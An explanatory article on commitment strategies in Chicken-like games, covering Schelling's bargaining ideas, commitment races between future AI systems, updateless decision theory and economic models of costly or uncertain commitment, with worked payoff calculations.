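# Careful commitment in Chicken-like games: how rational bargainers can avoid binding themselves to incompatible threats

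## Chicken, commitment and mutual defection

Chicken is a two-player game in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two drivers head towards each other on a road with room for one. Each can hold course (Dare) or give way (Swerve). Each most wants to hold course while the other gives way, but would rather give way than crash. Economists and political scientists use the game as a model of strikes, price haggling and nuclear crises, where each side hopes the other will concede and both lose heavily if neither does.

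In Chicken, a driver who visibly cannot swerve wins, because the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit to going straight, but if both do, they crash. Careful commitment strategies are bargaining policies that keep some of the advantage of committing while making incompatible commitments less likely or less harmful. The phrase is a working label, not an established term. The ideas it covers come from bargaining theory, decision theory, the study of programs that can read one another, and recent work on negotiation between AI systems.

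### The game without commitment

Suppose the drivers, A and B, value the four outcomes as follows, with A's payoff first.

| | B Swerves | B Dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A Swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A Dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has two in which neither player randomises: A Dares and B Swerves, or the reverse. If B is going to Dare, A gets 1 by Swerving and 0 by Daring. If B is going to Swerve, A gets 4 by Daring and 3 by Swerving. Both Swerving produces the largest total, but it is not an equilibrium because each driver would want to switch to Daring. If both Dare, they each get 0, which is the worst outcome for both and is usually called mutual defection. The other three outcomes are all Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change could help one driver without hurting the other.

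The drivers are in identical positions, so nothing in the game tells them which of the two equilibria to expect. Each has to act on a guess. Let *q* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will Dare. Then A's expected payoffs are:

- from Daring, 4(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 4 − 4*q*
- from Swerving, 3(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 3 − 2*q*

Daring is better only when *q* is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the two moves have the same expected payoff, so A is willing to choose at random, as is B in the same position. If each Dares with probability 1/2, neither can do better by changing, so this is the game's third equilibrium, a "mixed" one. The drivers then crash one time in four, and each expects a payoff of 2, one point less than if both had Swerved.

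Slantchev (2014) derives the general formula in the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. If *V* is the payoff from victory, *S* from the status quo, *D* from defeat and *W* from war, each player escalates with probability (*V* − *S*) / (*V* − *S* + *D* − *W*), which gives 1/2 for the numbers above. In Slantchev's example, victory is worth 1, the status quo 0, defeat −1 and war −5. Each side escalates one time in five, so war breaks out 4% of the time, although both sides rank war last and both know it. Slantchev concludes that a ruinous war does not prove that anybody blundered, because a gamble can be sound given what each side believed when it chose (*ex ante*) and still turn out disastrously (*ex post*). The essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the same distinction in reply to people who expect very capable AI systems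 to avoid conflict simply because conflict harms everyone.

The mixed equilibrium may not predict behavior well, because it requires each driver's guess about the other to be exactly right. The threshold for Daring doesn't require accurate guesses. However a driver forms a belief about the other, Daring is the better choice in this game only if the other driver is less than 50% likely to Dare.

### What a commitment changes

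In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins describes a driver who rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window. The other driver sees this and Swerves, because Swerving now yields 1 and not Swerving yields 0. The driver without a steering wheel gets 4, twice the expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium, while the other gets 1 instead of 2. A single commitment that is seen in time therefore avoids a crash and raises the combined payoff from 4 to 5.

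A commitment removes one's own later option to act otherwise, or attaches a penalty to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that a person deciding alone can never lose by having more options, since they can ignore the bad ones. But when an opponent can see the options, having more of them can hurt, so a commitment can help. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, put this as a paradox, "weakness is often strength", because a bargainer who is free to retreat invites the other side to wait for the retreat.

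*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) distinguishes "hard" commitment devices, which remove an option, from "soft" ones, which attach a penalty to it. The missing steering wheel is a hard device. In Schelling's example of a soft device, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for it. Buying at $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so refusing that price is no longer a bluff. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house. But as Schelling noted, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and the bargaining could then resume.

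A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to believe that whoever made it will follow through. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a landowner who wants a neighbour's plot and threatens to build a stinking sewage plant beside it unless the neighbour sells. Building the plant would hurt the landowner too, so the neighbour can ignore the threat. The landowner can give the neighbour a reason to sell by signing a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with an escape clause that applies only if the landowner gets the extra land.

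Binding oneself to a threat is different from convincing the other side of it. Schelling's later chapter *The Art of Commitment* observes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, while some Frenchmen doubted that they would defend France, whatever Washington announced. The film *Dr. Strangelove* shows the opposite failure. The Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer any nuclear attack automatically, which makes the commitment completely firm, but keeps it secret, so it deters no one and the world blows up. Commitments that the other side sees late or cannot check cause milder forms of the same problem.

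In accident cases, courts sometimes ask which party had the "last clear chance" to prevent a collision. Schelling used this phrase to describe successful commitment, which leaves the last clear chance to the other party and makes sure they fully understand that they have it. This works only if the other party can still prevent the collision.

### Two commitments at once

Schelling illustrated the problem with an imaginary culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, and everyone knows it. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, and the seller will accept it if they would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale. If the seller had first said "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer would have paid that. The first firm offer therefore wins, and the two never deadlock, because the slower party always hears the faster one's offer before speaking.

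Schelling then supposes that the parties bargain by post. An offer binds its writer once it is signed, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer signs for $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is in the post, so there is no sale, although any price in between would have suited both. Neither party has been foolish or slow, and each would gladly have given way if it had read the other's letter before signing.

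A calculation with the Chicken payoffs shows how much harm unseen commitments can do. Suppose that before the game each driver decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to sign and post a letter that binds its writer to Dare. A driver who has not signed reads the other's letter in time to Swerve. If only one driver signs, the signer gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both sign, they crash and get 0. If neither signs, they play the ordinary game, worth 2 to each in the mixed equilibrium. When the other driver signs with probability *r*, signing yields an expected 4(1 − *r*) and not signing yields *r* + 2(1 − *r*), or 2 − *r*. Signing is therefore better whenever *r* is below 2/3. In the symmetric equilibrium each driver signs with probability 2/3, so both sign in four cases out of nine. Including the crashes that happen when neither signs, the drivers collide in 17 cases out of 36,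 nearly half, compared with a quarter in the ordinary game. Each driver's expected payoff falls from 2 to 4/3, whereas a driver who alone could sign, in plain view of the other, would get 4.

(The exact figures depend on what happens when no letters go out. If two unbound drivers could count on both Swerving, signing would pay only when *r* was below 1/2, the original threshold.)

Schelling expected fear of this outcome to restrain people, because recognising that the other side may be committing at the same moment is a reason not to commit. The arithmetic only partly supports this: fear keeps the drivers from signing every time, but they still sign far too often for their own good. The fear also affects the two sides unequally. A party who is known to be unreachable by letter has an advantage, because the other side cannot write to dissuade them from signing and can avert the stalemate only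 by holding back. This is one source of a commitment race, in which each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has done.

Real negotiations seldom come down to two moves, and there the same failure takes the form of incompatible demands, such as two claims to 60% of one resource. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models two players who can make costly commitments to demand some share of a surplus. If the shares are incompatible, neither player gets anything in that period. In every equilibrium of the one-period version, a player who commits to anything commits to demanding the whole surplus, despite the risk of getting nothing.

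### Why the cure for the Prisoner's Dilemma is not enough

Much of what people know about cooperation comes from a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In Slantchev's notation, the Prisoner's Dilemma has the ranking *V* > *S* > *W* > *D* and Chicken has *V* > *S* > *D* > *W*, so the games differ only in the order of the two worst outcomes. If each driver gets 1 for a crash and 0 for Swerving alone, the table above becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Daring is always the better choice.

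A well-known solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is a conditional commitment, which depends on what the other side does or has committed to. In the standard case, given by Dafoe and colleagues, one player commits to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates. The other player can no longer exploit the first and must choose between joint cooperation and joint defection, so it prefers to cooperate. An unconditional promise to cooperate would not create this incentive. However, conditional commitments are harder to build. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that when each commitment depends on the other's, the set of possible commitments becomes recursive and potentially infinite, and that such schemes require the players to disclose their commitment strategies or even their source code.

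In Chicken, a driver can try the same conditional commitment that cures mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by committing to Swerve if the other Swerves and to Dare if the other Dares. This works against an opponent who has made no commitment, since the opponent must choose between getting 3 by Swerving and 0 by Daring. But if the opponent has already irrevocably committed to Dare, the two crash. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would want to answer defection with defection anyway, but a driver who answers Dare with Dare gets one point less than by Swerving. The driver must therefore be bound to the threat, and carrying it out does real damage when it fails to deter the opponent.

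The opponent may well have thrown out the steering wheel, because they would rather get a payoff of 4 than 3. Players in Chicken disagree about which efficient outcome to choose, whereas players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can agree to move from joint defection to joint cooperation and only need a way to enforce the agreement. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* calls the Prisoner's Dilemma kind a collective action problem, posed by nature, and the Chicken kind a bargaining problem, posed by the other agents. Better technology for keeping promises helps with collective action, but it may not help with bargaining because it also makes threats more binding.

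Political scientists had drawn a similar distinction earlier. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) defines a bargaining problem as one in which several self-enforcing agreements would each be better for everyone than no agreement, but the parties rank them differently. Fearon calls Chicken a "minimal model" of this problem and uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to model the later problem of enforcing whatever the parties agree to. States negotiating an arms treaty usually face both problems, in that order. Chicken is minimal in that its two-by-two table leaves out the offers and counteroffers of actual bargaining, as well as the parties' uncertainty, which is common, about how little the other would accept.

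*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that a coin toss is a natural way to settle symmetric bargaining problems. In Chicken, a coin that both drivers can see would decide who Dares. Each driver then has an expected payoff of 2.5, nobody crashes, and the loser has no reason to disobey, since Swerving against a driver who Dares yields 1 instead of 0. This works well if both drivers accept the coin and neither has already committed, but a driver who committed before the toss will ignore it. Where the positions are unequal, the parties may not agree on what would be fair. The paper gives a game whose two efficient equilibria have payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The first has the larger total and the second treats the worse-off player better, so a person could reasonably defend either.

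### What a careful strategy has to achieve

The most obvious aim is to have fewer double commitments. A driver can avoid them entirely by always Swerving, but an opponent who knows this will Dare every time and leave that driver with a payoff of 1. So a careful strategy also has to avoid inviting exploitation, meaning that the other side should not gain by becoming more aggressive in response to it.

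The remaining aim is to reduce the losses when two commitments do collide, but this can work against the other two aims. Suppose each driver gets 0.5 from a crash instead of 0. By Slantchev's formula, each now Dares with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium, up from 1/2. They crash with probability 4/9, and each expects about 1.67, down from 2. The milder crash leaves both drivers worse off because it leads them to Dare more often. Softening the crash helps only if something also keeps the drivers from Daring more often once they know about it.

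## Why rational agents may race to commit

When the drivers bargained by post, each had only to decide whether to sign. A driver who can also choose when to sign has a reason to do it early, before any letter from the other side can arrive. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, built a general argument on this, with an eye to future AI systems that could bind themselves by rewriting their own code. It has four steps:

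1. An agent guided only by consequences gives in to a credible commitment once it learns of it, if resisting would cost more.
2. Such agents therefore gain by committing before the others do.
3. An agent that commits early knows little about the world or about the agents it will meet.
4. Some of these ill-informed commitments will be incompatible, and agents that cannot withdraw them will clash.

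Kokotajlo calls these agents consequentialists, in a narrower sense than moral philosophers usually use. They choose by expected consequences alone, so they don't care whether someone deliberately made their options bad. Kokotajlo calls them "cowards" because they adapt to threats already in place, and also "bullies" because they threaten anyone they expect to back down. Kokotajlo described the claims as "weakly held" but added in 2020 that the problem now seemed one of the most important to think about.

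### Giving in, and going first

It is hard to dispute that, in a single game of Chicken, a consequentialist gives in to a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel, regardless of how the wheel came off. The claim weakens when there are later games. Suppose a second opponent will Dare against a driver who gave way in the first game and Swerve for one who didn't. Giving way earns the driver 1 in each game, while crashing earns 0 in the first and 4 in the second, provided the driver can still play after the crash. Kokotajlo accepts this, noting that even a consequentialist won't hand over lunch money to a school bully if that invites much more bullying. The argument concerns encounters where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for the effects on later games to outweigh the current one.

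Kokotajlo also suggests that the race can survive in repeated games, citing the folk theorem. According to this theorem, patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any division of the gains that leaves each better off than it could make itself alone, as long as each expects to be punished for departing from it. A lopsided division can therefore last once both players expect it, but the theorem doesn't determine whose preferred division they will come to expect. Kokotajlo later said that the theorem was included for intuition and proved nothing about who wins.

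Committing first helps a driver only if the other finds out in time, so a driver could put on a blindfold so that the other gains nothing by throwing out their steering wheel. This doesn't end the race to commit, because a blindfolded driver has to act on whatever they believed beforehand, and will Dare if they expect the other to Swerve.

An agent that commits early also gives up the chance to use what it would learn later. Kokotajlo compares this tradeoff to the centipede game, in which two players take turns at a growing pot of money. At each turn a player can take the larger share, which ends the game, or pass. Both would do well by passing for a long time, but each wants to take the money just before the other does, so in the standard analysis the first player takes it on the first turn. Similarly, agents in a commitment race would all benefit from learning more before committing, but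 each has a reason to commit before the others.

### How bad would the early commitments be?

Kokotajlo argues that even a clever agent may fail to choose a safer commitment, because the pressure to commit early cuts short the thinking that would reveal the danger. Two AI systems might each resolve to punish bullies, then meet years later and go to war because they had adopted slightly different standards of fairness. They could write exceptions into their threats, but working out the right ones takes time. An agent might also discover along the way that some opponent will threaten it whatever it does, and making an exception for that opponent would mean giving in.

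Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, which counts against the last step of the argument. Kokotajlo replies that people can't simply choose to be resolute for life, whereas a program might do so by changing its code, and that others may find the program's resolve easier to believe. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than any human, and people do fight where there is no authority to keep order. These are reasons to expect AI systems to differ from people, but we can't infer from them how often AI systems would clash. Kokotajlo claims only that the stakes justify much more work on preventing disaster, not that disaster is the default.

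### What "first" means

Kokotajlo's "first" refers to the order in which choices depend on each other, not their order in time. Suppose that B will commit to Dare on Tuesday without considering A. On Monday, A predicts this from what it knows about B and decides to Swerve. A decided a day earlier, but B was first in Kokotajlo's sense because A's choice depended on B's, not the other way around.

An agent can therefore put itself at a disadvantage by thinking. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that guessing what the other side will do is already a crude simulation of it, and that even working through the game's incentives can reveal information the agent would rather not have. Soto imagines a player who notices this early and quickly commits to aggression to avoid learning anything else. This works only if the other side can predict that player better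 than chance. One reader of Soto's essay noted that agents can make themselves unpredictable by basing their choices on random numbers that no rival could compute in advance.

Philosophers had argued over closely related reasoning decades before. Edward McClennen attacked an assumption of standard game theory that Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls Mutual Predictability. Under this assumption, a rational player is convinced throughout their deliberation that the opponent will have foreseen whatever they conclude. McClennen thought this would license a player in a simultaneous game to act as if they moved first and the opponent then responded. In the running example, such a player expects 4 from Dare, because the opponent would answer with Swerve, and 1 from Swerve, because the opponent would answer with Dare, so they choose Dare. If both drivers reason like this,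 they crash, and McClennen concluded that the assumption was untenable.

Gibbard agreed that the reasoning is foolish but denied that it follows from the assumption. A player who trusts both sides to find the rational move can accept "If I am going to Dare, my opponent expects me to", which is about evidence, but has no grounds for "If I were to Dare, my opponent would expect me to", which is about what the choice would cause. For all the player knows so far, Swerving is the rational move, in which case the opponent expects a Swerve and would be surprised by a Dare.

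Gibbard compares this to someone who adds slowly but reliably, has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. Before adding, this person can accept that if they are going to mark $130, then $130 is the right answer. But marking $130 because it is more than $125 would be wishful thinking.

On Gibbard's account, the standard requirement is that a strategy do at least as well as any alternative against the opponent's best reply to that strategy. With that reply held fixed, both Daring (4 against 3) and Swerving (1 against 0) meet the requirement, so it doesn't settle which to choose in Chicken. A visible commitment changes this because B really would respond if A were to throw out the wheel. Gibbard grants that a driver with good reason to believe the opponent would respond could reasonably drive straight on, but an agent doesn't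 become the first mover by reasoning as if it were.

Even if two agents have full access to each other's workings, they may not both be able to predict what the other will do. Gibbard imagines two robots that can't randomise and can read each other's programs. They play ampeh, a Ghanaian jumping game in which one player tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to land on a different foot. If each robot could predict the other in time, both would win. That is impossible, so at least one of them must fail to predict the other in time.

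### Would sane agents race at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent. In his view, a sane agent would refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, however early the other side had committed to them. He compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where standard theory held that two perfectly rational players must defect in a single round. Yudkowsky suspected that they could do better and developed a new decision theory to show how. He is equally suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first gets nearly everything.

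In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that we can learn much about a bargaining problem from success with a collective action problem. Agents can also end up in conflict without anyone having been foolish. Conflict is always wasteful *ex post*, but the best *ex ante* strategy for an agent that doesn't know the other's strategy may still carry a real risk of it.

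More intelligence would shrink this risk if agents were uncertain only about things they had not yet found out, but DiGiovanni describes two other sources of uncertainty. The first is private information. Two rivals could avoid a fight by dividing the prize according to each side's chance of winning it, but each may suspect the other of exaggerating its chances and have no way to check. The second is commitment, which creates uncertainty that the agents have a reason to keep. An agent that waits to hear the other's demand before making its own can no longer influence that demand.

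DiGiovanni doesn't expect very aggressive demands to be the norm, since more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. But fair-minded agents could reliably avoid conflict only if virtually all agents able to enter high-stakes bargaining settled on the same policy, or if each could count on the other to adapt to its own policy.

DiGiovanni finds it implausible that agents will converge on how to bargain, or that an agent can count on its opponent to adapt. Agents may have to bargain before they are capable enough to have converged. Even with the same decision theory, they might model the situation differently or attend to different evidence, and which bargaining methods work depends on the opponents they have met. An agent that refuses to adjust its policy for fear of exploitation also can't be very confident that its opponent will adjust instead.

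Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these cases well, but was less sure that the AI systems people actually build would. But Kokotajlo became more hopeful about the incentives, because real agents seldom begin as pure consequentialists. Evolution, culture or learning will have given many of them defences against exploitation, so an aggressor who expects to meet such agents has less to gain from committing.

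The running example shows roughly how many it would take. Suppose a share *s* of drivers reliably answer Dare with Dare and Swerve with Swerve. The rest swerve if their opponent commits to Dare, and otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2 to each side. A driver must decide whether to commit to Dare before learning which kind of opponent it faces.

- Committing yields 4(1 − *s*), since the resisters crash into the committed driver.
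- Staying free yields 3*s* + 2(1 − *s*), or 2 + *s*, since a free driver can Swerve with a resister and get 3.

Committing is better only while *s* is below 2/5, so the defences can remove the incentive to commit even if not every driver has them. But a resister does worse than a consequentialist against a driver already committed to Dare, getting 0 instead of 1. A would-be aggressor may also underestimate *s*, especially in a hurry, and commit anyway.

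Wei Dai, who formulated an influential decision theory discussed below and has thought about this problem on and off since 2009, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai said that everyone who worked on it seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place, and could not see how to turn Yudkowsky's handling of one particular game into a general theory. Dai suggested that perhaps everybody tries to win the race by being as clever as possible, or that the answer is some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists commitment races among several problems for which nobody had found a definitive answer.

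### Updatelessness

If the problem is that agents hurry to commit, it would help them to get the benefits of an early commitment without making one early. Updateless agents are appealing for this reason. They follow the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, whatever they have learned since. Dai formulated this idea as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Soto illustrates it with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the player for $100. If it lands tails, they give the player $1,000, but only if they predict that the player would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $1,000 minus half of $100, which is $450. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100. An agent that re-evaluates its options at that point will refuse, although before the toss it would have promised to pay if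 given the chance. An updateless agent will pay even without having made such a promise.

In Chicken, an updateless driver who learns that the other has committed to Dare doesn't necessarily Swerve. If a policy of Daring regardless looked best at the outset, because opponents who foresaw it would have Swerved, the driver Dares. Such an agent seems to have no reason to race to commit, since it can later do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni notes that this assumes a lot: the agent must be able to act this way when the time comes, and its opponent must believe that it will.

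The earlier standpoint may also have left something out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies this case using a game between Alice and a predictor, who moves first but foresees how Alice will respond. Alice gets 0 if she Dares and the predictor Swerves, −1 if she Swerves and the predictor Dares, and −10 if both Dare. If her policy is to Dare no matter what, an ordinary predictor Swerves.

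Now suppose there is a probability *p* that the predictor is "crazy" and always Dares. Daring no matter what is then worth −10*p* to Alice, while giving way to a Dare is worth −1, so she should give way if *p* is above 1/10. (With the payoffs of the running example, where crashing is only one point worse than giving way, the threshold would be 3/4.)

Suppose, though, that crazy predictors have never crossed Alice's mind. She settles on Daring and then, to her surprise, sees the predictor Dare, which makes her think of them. What she does next depends on the kind of updateless agent she is:

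- If she is *closed-minded*, she sticks to her plan and crashes.
- If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that is best on that revised starting belief. If she would have split her belief evenly between the two types, *p* is 1/2 and she gives way.

The open-minded Alice adds the missing possibility to her starting belief and chooses a policy as if from the beginning. This differs from ordinary learning, in which she would treat the Dare as evidence that this predictor is crazy.

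Open-mindedness therefore lets an agent fix commitments it made only because it hadn't thought of something, such as another impartial standard of fairness it would have accepted. But it also lets others manipulate the agent. An ordinary predictor can Dare to make Alice think of crazy predictors, knowing that she will then give way. It would have Swerved if Alice had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general both follow the policy that is best on its revised beliefs and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer that it follow that policy, and accept that it will sometimes be exploited.

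### Two updateless drivers

Alice's predictor adapts to her policy, but an updateless opponent may not. When both drivers are updateless, each wants the other's choice to depend on its own, but not the reverse. DiGiovanni points out that if each therefore ignores the other's demands, they are back in simultaneous Chicken and can rely only on their starting beliefs.

Suppose each driver started out believing that the other would Dare with probability 0.3. Daring is then worth 4 − 4 × 0.3 = 2.8, and Swerving is worth 3 − 2 × 0.3 = 2.4. Both Dare, and both get 0. Neither driver has failed to think of anything, so open-mindedness finds nothing to repair. A driver who started at 0.6 would have compared 1.6 for Daring with 1.8 for Swerving, and Swerved. The result depends entirely on the beliefs that the two happened to start with:

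| A's belief that B will Dare | B's belief that A will Dare | What they do | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Both Dare | 0, 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | A Dares, B Swerves | 4, 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Both Swerve | 3, 3 |

The 0.3 estimate held by the drivers in the top row could be accurate for the opponents they were likely to meet, even though each of these two drivers was certain to Dare. For example, 30% of drivers in a population might hold this belief and Dare, while the other 70% are more fearful and Swerve. Over many random meetings, the drivers who Dare would average 2.8, which is better than the 2.4 they would get by Swerving. They would also crash in three meetings out of ten.

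The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can easily resist an opponent's influence by committing before it simulates the opponent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw related to the problem above and fell back on the more modest claim that the proposed solution would keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Two agents who both refuse to look at each other before committing are in much the same position as the drivers in the table.

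Soto sees a fundamental trade-off here. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond better to its circumstances, but it also gives leverage to anyone who can exploit that dependence. The agent cannot avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything it had learned.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent should never need to remain ignorant of anything, because it will react to information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that talk of agents being "scared" to learn had been a caricature for illustration. But the earlier self still has to decide, using only its starting beliefs, which later actions may depend on which information. Agents with different starting beliefs will choose different policies, and those policies can conflict.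 Yudkowsky's correction seems to remove the fear of learning without changing any row of the table.

Another reader proposed that agents should always act on what they work out by thinking and be updateless only about what they observe. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking, and the race to commit before thinking would stop. Soto doubted that the two kinds of information can be sharply separated. The larger worry was that some agents would ignore the rule, hoping to profit from those who followed it. The reader was willing to lose some value in such cases for a theory that never penalises clear thought.

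It is unclear how common updateless agents would be. Soto compares them to gamblers who bet heavily on their first estimate and tend not to last as long as more cautious ones. But agents who always adapt to their opponents might lose most of their resources to exploiters. Soto doesn't expect greater intelligence to settle the matter, because the opponents become more intelligent too. A Go program that improves will beat humans more easily, but not copies of itself, and bargaining between equally capable agents may be more like playing against a copy. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent systems could easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races.

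## Commitments that can fail or be withdrawn at a cost

The drivers in the earlier examples could not be released once they had bound themselves, but few real commitments are that strong. A union leader who has promised members a large raise can still sign for less, at some risk of losing the job, and a government's public position may become untenable when the facts behind it change. Weaker commitments leave two parties with incompatible demands a way out, but they also make it less dangerous to commit in the first place. Economists have modeled both effects since the 1980s. In some models conflict is unavoidable, while in others the parties agree at once.

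### A cost that nobody knows in advance

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) formalizes Schelling's account of commitment. Two bargainers have a surplus worth 1 to divide, and each announces a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands are compatible, they have a deal. If not, each must either stick to their demand or accept what the other has offered, again without seeing the other's choice. If both stick, both get nothing. Backing down has a cost, and each bargainer learns their own cost, but not the other's, only after announcing a demand and before deciding whether to back down.

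*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives a simplified version with only two possible costs. With probability *q*, backing down would cost a bargainer more than the whole surplus, so they are stuck with their demand. Otherwise, backing down costs nothing. For any *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the bargainers make incompatible demands and, with probability *q*², both are stuck. When *q* is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of an impasse.

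It may seem odd that unreliable commitments are the ones that make some conflict inevitable. To see why, suppose *q* is 0.2 and B demands half. A could also demand half and get 0.5 for certain. If A demands 0.58 instead, B will back down if able to, because accepting is worth at least 0.42 to B and sticking is worth at most 0.4 (half the surplus, times the 80% chance that A can back down). There are then four possibilities:

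- Both are stuck (4%), and A gets nothing.
- Only A is stuck (16%), and A gets 0.58.
- Only B is stuck (16%), so A backs down and gets 0.5.
- Neither is stuck (64%), so both back down. In Dutta's version they split the difference, which gives A 0.54.

A's expected payoff is about 0.518, slightly more than A would get from an even split. Demanding more than half is worth the risk because A will probably be able to back down, so an even split cannot be an equilibrium.

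### Attempts that fail by chance

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, removed the decision to back down. In their model, each bargainer either stays flexible or pays a small cost *c* to attempt a commitment to some minimum share, and the attempt succeeds or fails purely by chance. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, give an example of how an attempt might fail. A country enters climate talks insisting that each country's effort should be proportional to its net emissions per person. Then new evidence shows that its own emissions are much higher than it thought. The argument for its position no longer serves its interests, so its negotiators are free to consider other terms.

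The rules for dividing the surplus are in Miettinen (2022), *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a survey chapter in Karagözoğlu and Hyndman (2022), *Bargaining*. If only one side is committed, the other can accept whatever that commitment leaves. If neither is committed, they split the surplus as they would have without commitments, which we assume here means equally. If both are committed to incompatible shares, they lose the surplus.

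Ellingsen and Miettinen solve the model by striking out every option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then repeating the process with the options that remain:

1. Nobody commits to half or less, since a flexible bargainer gets at least as much without paying *c*.
2. Nobody commits to a share between half and everything. After the first step, any two successful commitments must collide. Demanding 0.7 is therefore as risky as demanding everything, and it wins less when the other side turns out to be uncommitted.
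3. Each side is left with two options, to stay flexible or to try to claim everything.

If attempts to commit never fail, the remaining game is a form of Chicken, where claiming everything corresponds to Dare and staying flexible to Swerve. In two of the three possible outcomes, one side takes the whole surplus. In the third, both sides choose at random and conflict is likely. With an even split, each side claims everything with probability 1 − 2*c*, so at a cost of *c* = 0.01 both sides do so 96% of the time, which leads to conflict. In an earlier paper on the same case, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that the only alternative to costly conflict was a relationship in which one side has nearly all the authority.

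Now suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, which is less than 1, and that the rival is attempting to claim everything. A flexible bargainer gets half if the rival's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, for an expected (1 − *q*)/2. A bargainer who also attempts to claim everything gets:

- everything if their own attempt succeeds and the rival's fails, which adds *q*(1 − *q*)
- half if both attempts fail, which adds (1 − *q*)²/2
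- nothing if the rival's attempt succeeds

These add up to (1 − *q*²)/2, which is *q*(1 − *q*)/2 more than the flexible bargainer expects. Against a flexible rival the gain is *q*/2, which is larger. So if *c* is below *q*(1 − *q*)/2, each bargainer does better by trying to claim everything, whatever the rival does. Both sides therefore try, and they end in conflict with probability *q*².

When *q* is 0.9 and the rival is attempting commitment, attempting it too adds only 0.045 to a bargainer's expected share. If both attempt it, each expects 0.095 before subtracting the cost of the attempt, compared with 0.5 if both stay flexible, because they lose the whole surplus 81% of the time.

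The possibility of failure turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. When attempts never failed, a bargainer who was sure that the other would claim everything had no reason to attempt a commitment too. Now the other's attempt has a one in ten chance of failing, and a bargainer who has also made an attempt may then take everything. The two lopsided outcomes, which avoided conflict, are therefore no longer equilibria. Unlike the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, the prediction that both will attempt commitment doesn't depend on accurate guesses about what the other will do.

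The result depends on a low cost of attempting commitment. At *q* = 0.99, the cost must be below about 0.005, or half a percent of the surplus. At a somewhat higher cost, a bargainer facing an aggressive rival would rather stay flexible, and the game is Chicken again. Miettinen accepts that the most extreme prediction, near-certain conflict, requires almost perfect commitments at almost no cost, and that such commitments seem as unlikely as perfect ones.

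### How weak is weak enough?

The probability of conflict in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model falls quickly as commitments become less reliable. At *q* = 0.5 it is 25%, and at *q* = 0.1 only 1%. But a small reduction in reliability may not reduce conflict if people respond by trying to commit more often.

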